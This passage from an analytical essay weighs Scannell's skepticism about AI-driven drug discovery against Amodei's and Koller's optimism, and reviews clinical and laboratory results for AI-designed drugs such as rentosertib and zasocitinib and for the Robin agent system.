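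In the second part of their 2021 review, Bender and Cortés-Ciriano explain why biological data are much harder to learn from than pictures. They compare ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labeled images that helped start the boom in AI, with the roughly 1,000 drugs that have labels for liver damage. The drug labels are also less certain. A photograph usually either contains an object or doesn't, but whether a compound harms an animal's liver depends on the dose, the species, how the compound is given and what else the animal is taking. Even untreated animals sometimes have liver lesions.

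A system can also learn a misleading pattern from accurate data. The supplement to the 2026 Perspective describes a comparison of bitter and non-bitter compounds in which pieces of sugar rings best distinguished the bitter ones. Many natural products are bitter and also happen to contain sugars, but the sugars don't cause the bitterness. A chemist would spot this mistake immediately, but similar ones are harder to notice in data about a poorly understood disease.

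The correlations from Scannell's model show how much a bad test limits an AI system trained on it. In the simplest case, the system adds its own errors to those of the disease model, and the two correlations multiply. If the disease model's results correlate at 0.4 with results in patients (its predictive validity), and the system's predictions correlate at 0.9 with the disease model's results, then the system's predictions correlate at only 0.36 with results in patients. A company can use the system to score a billion compounds, but the scores are slightly less accurate than the disease model's own results.

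This is too pessimistic if the disease model's scores contain a lot of random noise, because a system that learns from many compounds can partly average the noise out. If noise made up half the variance in the scores, removing all of it would raise the correlation from 0.4 to about 0.57 (0.4 divided by the square root of 0.5), a huge gain by Scannell's arithmetic. But averaging can't remove an error that every experiment shares, such as a tumor model that grows much faster than most patients' tumors. I think the argument is right about these shared errors, which worry Scannell most.

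A company can also avoid much of the problem by training its systems on data from patients. Scannell and Singh criticize early AI companies that picked disease models because they suited machine learning, even though the models captured the disease poorly. Older companies often choose their models no more carefully. In the second part of the Drug Target Review article, Scannell says scientists mostly use whichever model their contractor offers or their PhD supervisor used.

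Bender, Scannell and their co-authors also think the field judges its AI systems by the wrong standard. Two systems can have the same overall accuracy even though one is better at finding the few compounds worth pursuing and the other at rejecting dangerous ones. Scannell and his co-authors want companies to check whether a system improves real decisions, such as which experiment to run or which project to stop, in addition to measuring how well it predicts test data.

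### More candidates, same trials

If AI makes drug candidates cheap while trials stay slow and expensive, more candidates will have to wait for trials. In *The Power of the Gatekeeper*, Pearlman (2026) reports that Bruce Booth, a biotech investor who believes in AI, expects a "drug abundance" that will worsen the industry's productivity problem. Pearlman compares this to a traffic jam at a toll booth, where a Ferrari gets through no faster than a Toyota.

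Scannell thinks something like this has already happened in cancer research, where about 1,500 compounds were in human trials by 2018, although cancer drugs have one of the highest failure rates in medicine. He calls this "gold-rush economics" and would be very surprised if the average company earned a good return, though he hasn't seen a proper analysis.

More candidates could still help if companies used the larger pool to pick better ones for a limited number of trials. But that depends on predictive validity, because companies need tests that can distinguish better candidates from worse ones. AI may also speed up trials, for example by finding suitable patients and drafting regulatory documents. However, computing power doesn't shorten the time doctors have to follow patients to see whether their disease gets better or worse.

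Scannell also claims that whoever controls the bottlenecks may collect most of the profit from AI. *Biopharmaceutical R&D outsourcing* (Billette de Villemeur, Scannell and Versaevel, 2021) sets out the theory behind this claim, which concerns a small company with a technology that can help find many different drugs. Working for one large drug company makes it cheaper to work for the next, so the large companies don't have to compete for exclusive access. And, as with better disease models, rivals can exploit a discovery without having paid for it, so each large company is tempted to let a competitor go first and then develop a slightly better drug. If they all think this way, none of them offers much for the technology, and in the theory its owner's expected profit falls to zero.

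A company that runs late-stage trials has a stronger position. It may not be able to recruit enough volunteers to test two rival vaccines at once, so the vaccine makers have to compete for its services.

Stock market returns fit the theory. A dollar invested in a range of large drug companies in 1980 would have grown to $114 by the end of 2015, but a dollar in biotech companies to only $8. In Innogen's *The hidden cost of R&D outsourcing*, Scannell wonders whether the trade in research has "transferred biotech profits to pharma, and pharma risk to biotech". Other possible explanations include investors paying too much for biotech shares.

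Even if the theory is right, it is mostly about who gets the money, so I would take it seriously as an investor but give it much less weight in predicting how many drugs AI will help produce. If AI doubled the number of drugs per dollar and large companies kept all the profit, patients would still get twice as many drugs for the same spending. Output would suffer only if poor returns discouraged people from building the technology. An AI company can protect itself by developing its own drugs, and Scannell repeats an old joke that every platform company becomes a product company.

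### Electric motors in steam-age factories

In his broadest argument, Scannell borrows a distinction from Fred Steward, a scholar of innovation. Some problems are "technoscientific", like the Apollo moon landings, and enough engineers with enough money can solve them. Others are "sociotechnical", like the spread of refrigeration through the food supply, and require businesses, regulators and working practices to change together over many years. Scannell considers the use of AI in drug research a sociotechnical problem, so he doesn't expect money and computing power to transform the field quickly.

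He illustrates this with the electrification of American factories. In a steam-powered factory, one enormous engine drove machines throughout the building through shafts and belts. When electricity arrived, owners replaced the engine with one enormous electric motor but kept the shafts and belts, so productivity barely rose. The big gains came over the next 20 or 30 years, as companies rebuilt their factories to bring power directly to each workstation. Scannell takes the comparison from Shaywitz, whose *Useful Fictions or Distorting Frames* (2026) traces it to the Stanford scholar Paul David. He suspects that many companies that call themselves "AI-native" have just added AI to old ways of working, and that nobody knows what the redesigned ways of working will look like.

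The analogy is a good reason to expect delay but not a small final effect, since electricity did eventually transform factories. The delay could be shorter this time, because a new company can organize itself around AI from the start. But a factory owner could rebuild the whole factory, whereas no drug company controls the regulators, hospitals and insurers that its products depend on. The argument therefore counts strongly against promises to cure all disease within a decade and only weakly against large gains over several decades.

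### How AI could help

Scannell's model implies that AI would be extremely valuable if it improved predictions about patients. The 2022 review estimates that raising the predictive validity of all the work before Phase I from 0.5 to 0.7 could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars for each drug that enters human trials. This estimate applies whether the improvement comes from AI or from a better mouse model.

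Vertex's work on cystic fibrosis, which Scannell and Singh describe in Drug Target Review, shows that a company needs a good model of a disease before faster testing helps it find more real drugs. A faulty chloride channel causes cystic fibrosis. Vertex tested compounds on patients' cells and looked for ones that got the channel working again. The same channel controls the salt in sweat, so a simple sweat test could show within days whether a drug was likely to improve patients' lungs over the long term.

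Scannell also thinks better models based on human biology could free chemists from having to work on one target at a time. Many psychiatric drugs act on several proteins, and he calls them "magic shotguns" rather than magic bullets. A test that showed a drug's combined effect on a patient's disease would let chemists improve it without knowing exactly which proteins mattered, provided the results were quick and clear enough to guide the next compound.

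Scannell is most enthusiastic about companies that start with realistic biology and then use AI to get more out of it. He guesses that Noetik is one of them and thinks it starts from human data. He also likes what Axiom appears to be doing to predict toxic side effects, and he praises Orakl Oncology, Valid Therapeutics and Biotx.ai, all of which he advises. He admits that he generally sees companies from the outside and guesses what they do.

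Scannell has other interests in this debate. He runs Etheros, a biotech company that has to persuade investors that animal results can predict what happens in patients. In 2021 he was also a paid adviser to Evaluate and Protodigm and an unpaid adviser to Molecule. These ties give him reasons to stress the quality of disease models, but his work for AI companies also gives him a reason to speak well of AI when they use it as he recommends.

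## The case for faster progress and the results of AI-designed drugs

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei predicted that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of medical progress in 5 to 10 years, enough to prevent Alzheimer's disease, eliminate most cancers and perhaps let people live to 150. This is one of the boldest and most detailed forecasts for AI in medicine. Amodei worked in biology before he became CEO of the AI company Anthropic.

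Those 5 to 10 years begin only when "powerful AI" exists. Amodei means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works alone for days or weeks, directs laboratory equipment and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He repeated this definition in a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. He thought such a system could arrive as early as 2026. Results from drugs that have reached late trials by now can't be used to refute his forecast, because companies started work on those drugs with much weaker AI, but they are still evidence about whether Scannell is right about where AI helps.

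### AI as a researcher

Amodei anticipated an objection close to Scannell's, that AI trained on bad data gives bad answers. He thinks people who raise it are picturing a tool for analyzing data, while he means a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, tells people or robots to run them, and invents new ways to measure living things. Scannell's premise is that AI mostly speeds up steps that weren't holding drug research back. A virtual biologist could work on the steps that do hold it back, including collecting better data.

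Amodei bases his estimate of a tenfold speedup on how he thinks biology advances, with about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, driving more than half of all progress. His examples include CRISPR gene editing, genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines and CAR-T, a treatment that reprograms a patient's immune cells. He believes that more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, because the same few people often make several of them and many came years later than they could have. Biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to use it to edit genes. He doesn't expect a hundredfold speedup, because some experiments have to follow others and cells take time to grow.

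Hindsight makes this look easier than it was, because nobody counts the bacterial curiosities that led to nothing useful. The argument is weaker on how discoveries become treatments. Amodei says the rest of medicine mostly follows from these tools, but his list includes genome sequencing, and the number of new drugs per dollar kept falling during most of the decades in which sequencing improved. CAR-T and mRNA vaccines fit his view better, and the usual counts of new drugs exclude both. His argument makes much faster progress in biology plausible, but it doesn't show that ten times as many tools would produce ten times as many treatments.

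He also cites AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as proof that AI can solve a problem people had failed to solve for decades. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* points out that AlphaFold had a large bank of known structures to learn from and a clear way to check its answers, while cancer researchers have neither. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress*, a direct response to Amodei, likewise says that biology lacks the high-quality datasets a superintelligence would need.

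Amodei and Scannell agree most closely about disease models. Amodei suggests that AI could develop cell models, animal models or simulations that predict results in people more accurately, which is the improvement Scannell calculates would be worth most. They disagree about how much of that improvement intelligence alone can provide. An AI system might design an excellent model of Alzheimer's disease, but researchers would still have few effective drugs to check it with.

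### Eroom's law in the debate about transformative AI

Skeptics also cite Eroom's law in broader arguments about AI and science, as a warning that better inputs need not produce more output. The dispute affects policy too. In *AI is not yet driving drug development*, Primack and Rychlewski (2026) report that AI advocates argue a slowdown in AI would delay life-saving medicines.

The decline in drugs per dollar ended in 2010, which is one reply to the warning and a reason not to extrapolate the old trend. But the warning doesn't depend on a continuing decline. Drugs per dollar have been roughly flat since then, while sequencing, gene editing and protein prediction have improved, so the gap between tools and output has kept widening.

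A better reply is that Eroom's law describes a period without automated researchers. Screening robots produced more results, but scientists still had to do all the thinking. A roughly hundredfold rise in real R&D spending between 1950 and 2010 did pay for many more human scientists, however, and yearly approvals barely rose. Amodei could answer that progress depends on a small number of exceptional people, and that AI could multiply them in a way that hiring can't.

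AstraZeneca's experience gives this answer some support. *Sources & Evidence* describes how the company became stricter about checking its targets, whether enough of the drug reached them, and which patients it enrolled. The share of its chosen candidates that made it through Phase III rose from 4 percent between 2005 and 2010 to 19 percent between 2012 and 2016. Better judgment apparently accounts for much of that gain, but this is a before-and-after comparison at one company, which chose what to change and interpreted the results itself. According to AstraZeneca, most of its remaining failures came from a wrong idea about the disease. Smarter researchers might have had better ideas, or they might have needed data that nobody had collected.

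### How much faster trials could go

Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so companies need huge studies to detect the benefit. Drugs that work very well get through trials faster. The Covid-19 mRNA vaccines took nine months, and he thinks about two months would have been justified.

The statistics support him on the size of trials. Suppose 40 percent of patients improve on the standard treatment. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drug that raises this to 50 percent, a company needs about 385 patients in each group. If the drug raises it to 80 percent, about 20 are enough. But small trials reveal little about safety. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that affects 1 patient in 1,000, a company has to treat about 3,000 people.

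In a 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei speculated that trials might take one year once AI designs better drugs. In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Ruxandra Teslo replied that he was confusing a trial's chance of success with its speed. Teslo, who has a doctorate in genomics and co-founded a project to make trials easier to run, agrees that AI will probably design better drug candidates, but argues that companies will still have to recruit patients, satisfy regulators and wait for the disease to run its course.

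Her main example is osteoporosis, which already has the kind of model Scannell wants. Rats without ovaries lose bone much as women do after menopause, and tests on them predict well which drugs will work. About 84 percent of osteoporosis drugs succeed in Phase III, compared with 58 percent of drugs in general. Yet only two candidates remain in late-stage development. A company has to show that its drug prevents fractures, which are infrequent and unpredictable, so a Phase III trial typically follows 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs between $500 million and $1 billion.

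Teslo's example shows that a good disease model isn't enough, but not that trial costs are the whole problem. Doctors can already prescribe cheap generic drugs for osteoporosis, so Scannell's "better than the Beatles" problem would also discourage investors. Teslo's broader evidence comes from a 2015 study of cancer research. Blood cancers attracted 112 percent more private R&D investment than solid tumors, and the FDA accepted early signs of benefit, such as a biological marker, in about 92 percent of blood cancer approvals but about half of the others. Blood cancers have also often been easier to treat, which may explain part of the investment gap.

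She wants regulators to accept more of these early markers, although one effort to qualify bone density as a marker for osteoporosis took 12 years. She would also let most early trials begin once an ethics committee approves them, as Australia does. AI systems need patient data to make good predictions about patients, and much of that data can come only from trials. This fits Scannell's view that quick tests in people helped make the 1950s productive.

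*Sources & Evidence* estimates that, under the present system, AI might cut 12 to 18 months, or 11 to 17 percent, from the 108 months between choosing a candidate and launching the drug. The 108 months comprise 54 of treating and observing patients, 26 of running the trials, 16 of regulatory review and 12 of preparation. The estimate leaves the time for treatment and observation almost unchanged, so it assumes that Amodei is wrong about large effects. He could be right about an infection or a fast-growing tumor, where a dramatic benefit shows quickly. For a drug meant to prevent dementia twenty years later, researchers would first need an early marker they could trust.

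### Measuring human biology

Daphne Koller, an AI researcher who founded the drug company insitro, thinks the main obstacle comes earlier, in finding the mechanism behind a disease. She treats this as the first of three tasks in drug discovery, followed by making a drug that acts on the mechanism and showing that the drug helps patients. Most of AI's visible progress has been on the second task. insitro's *Introducing Deep Phenotype* summarizes her essay "Drug Discovery Has No Magic Wands" as a warning against building "better keys" for the "wrong locks".

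Records of why drugs fail support her argument. *Sources & Evidence*, the companion to her essay, cites a study of 640 drugs that entered late-stage trials between 1998 and 2008. Just over half failed, 57 percent of them because they didn't work well enough and 17 percent because of safety. Chemists have solved some other problems. Poor absorption or processing by the body caused about 40 percent of failures in 1991 but only about 10 percent by 2000, after companies began testing for it early. This was a success for fast laboratory tests that predicted how drugs would behave in people.

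Koller thinks researchers have measured far too little human biology for AI to work out the causes of most diseases. Humans have about 19,400 protein-coding genes and several hundred cell types, so switching off each gene in each cell type would take roughly ten million experiments. Researchers have tested about ten thousand changes in fewer than a hundred cellular settings, mostly cell lines that grow easily in the laboratory. Animal studies don't make up for the missing human data. The two most widely used genetic mouse models of Alzheimer's disease reproduce only about 30 percent of the protein changes that occur in people.

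This strengthens Scannell's argument about bad data, but Koller is more hopeful about fixing the problem. She expects AI to transform human health eventually, and she doesn't think companies need a complete map of biology first. She thinks they could collect data on how human cells respond to specific changes and build models of particular diseases. Her company does this kind of work, so she has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

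Others want to go further and simulate cells. Greka (2026), in *Building the Drug Discovery Engine of the Future with AI-Empowered Nodal Biology*, sees predicting how human cells respond to any disease-causing change as the key to finding targets faster. The head of the research organization Biohub makes a similar case in TIME's *If AI Can Model Cells, Science Can Deliver Cures* (2026) and expects dramatic progress far sooner than 50 years from now. By Scannell's reasoning, a perfect virtual cell would predict what happens in patients only about as well as the real cell does. It could still help by standing in for human cells that researchers can rarely obtain, such as living neurons from people with early Alzheimer's.

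Better instruments might matter more than bigger datasets. In *AI for Bio Doesn't Need More Data*, Plesa (2026) explains that current tools can be fast, measure many things at once or keep the cell alive, but can't do all three. The most detailed methods kill the cell, so they can measure it only once. Amodei would presumably put an instrument without this limit on his list of discoveries for AI to make, so Plesa's argument supports his focus on measurement, while also showing how much biologists' instruments still need to improve.

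Semafor reported in July 2026 that some drugs close to market had come from "brute-force analyses of massive datasets" instead of elegant hypotheses. This need not contradict Scannell, who objects to brute force in poor disease models. Large datasets from people can improve predictions, as human genetics already has.

### Results in patients

Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, counted the results up to the end of 2023. Of 24 AI-discovered drugs that had finished Phase I, 21 succeeded, well above the usual rate. In Phase II, 4 of 10 succeeded, about average. The Phase I results suggest that AI helps chemists make safer or more drug-like molecules. We can conclude very little from the Phase II results, because with only ten drugs the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent.

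Rentosertib comes closer than most AI-designed drugs to testing whether AI can choose the right target. Insilico Medicine used AI both to pick the target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that gave the drug or a placebo to 71 people whose lungs were gradually scarring. After 12 weeks, the 18 patients on the highest daily dose could breathe out an average of 98 milliliters more air than at the start, while the 17 on placebo could breathe out 20 milliliters less. However, the researchers designed the trial mainly to check safety, and the uncertainty ranges for the two groups overlapped. This is an encouraging first sign that AI found a useful target, but only a longer and much larger trial could show that the drug keeps patients well for longer.

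Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, has much stronger evidence. Nimbus Therapeutics developed it with the software company Schrödinger, using physics-based simulation and machine learning, so whether it counts as an AI drug depends on the definition. Takeda later bought it. Campbell (2026), in *EADV 2026*, reports a Phase III trial against deucravacitinib, an existing drug for the same target. After 16 weeks, 36.5 percent of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 13.9 percent on deucravacitinib. Two other Phase III trials, with 693 and 1,108 patients, compared zasocitinib with a placebo and another psoriasis drug. By week 16, about three-quarters of patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear scalps, compared with 7 and 13 percent on placebo in the two trials, according to Chovatiya (2026), in *Q&A*. The FDA should decide on approval in mid-March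 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

These trials show that better molecular design can bring patients a large benefit, more than a strict reading of Scannell's argument about chemistry would suggest. They don't show that computers can find new biology, because the older drug had already shown that zasocitinib's target was a good one.

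The industry already has plenty of drugs for familiar targets. By 2024, about a quarter of all drug-target pairings involved just 37 targets. The number of new targets entering development had fallen from about 100 a year before the pandemic to 30, even though the number of active drug programs had nearly doubled since 2015. In *The Anti-Scaling Law in Biology*, liangchang worries that AI will worsen this crowding before it improves drug development.

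AI is also part of a personalized cancer treatment that has reached Phase III. Merck and Moderna use it to choose which features of a patient's tumor an mRNA therapy should teach the immune system to attack, and they give the therapy with the cancer drug Keytruda. Primack and Rychlewski call this perhaps the most notable late-stage use of AI, and according to the announcement they link to, the trial met its goals for keeping patients free of cancer. The trial didn't compare AI's choices with another way of choosing, so the benefit can be credited only to the treatment as a whole. Investors have put more than $40 billion into AI drug companies this decade, but Primack and Rychlewski found very few medicines that had got past Phase II.

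### Results in the laboratory

Robin, which the nonprofit laboratory FutureHouse described in *Nature* in May 2026, is closer to Amodei's virtual biologist. It is a group of AI agents that read papers, propose experiments and analyze the results, while people do the laboratory work. The team asked it to find a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin suggested helping cells at the back of the eye clear away debris, and after a first round of experiments it proposed ripasudil, an existing glaucoma drug. Ripasudil increased this clearing in cultured cells, and Robin then suggested an experiment to find out why.

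This is good evidence that AI can handle much of the reasoning in early research. A drug that doctors already use could also enter trials sooner than a new molecule. But nobody knows how well a drug's ability to clear debris in a dish predicts whether patients keep their sight, and Scannell would want to know that before counting the result as progress toward a treatment.
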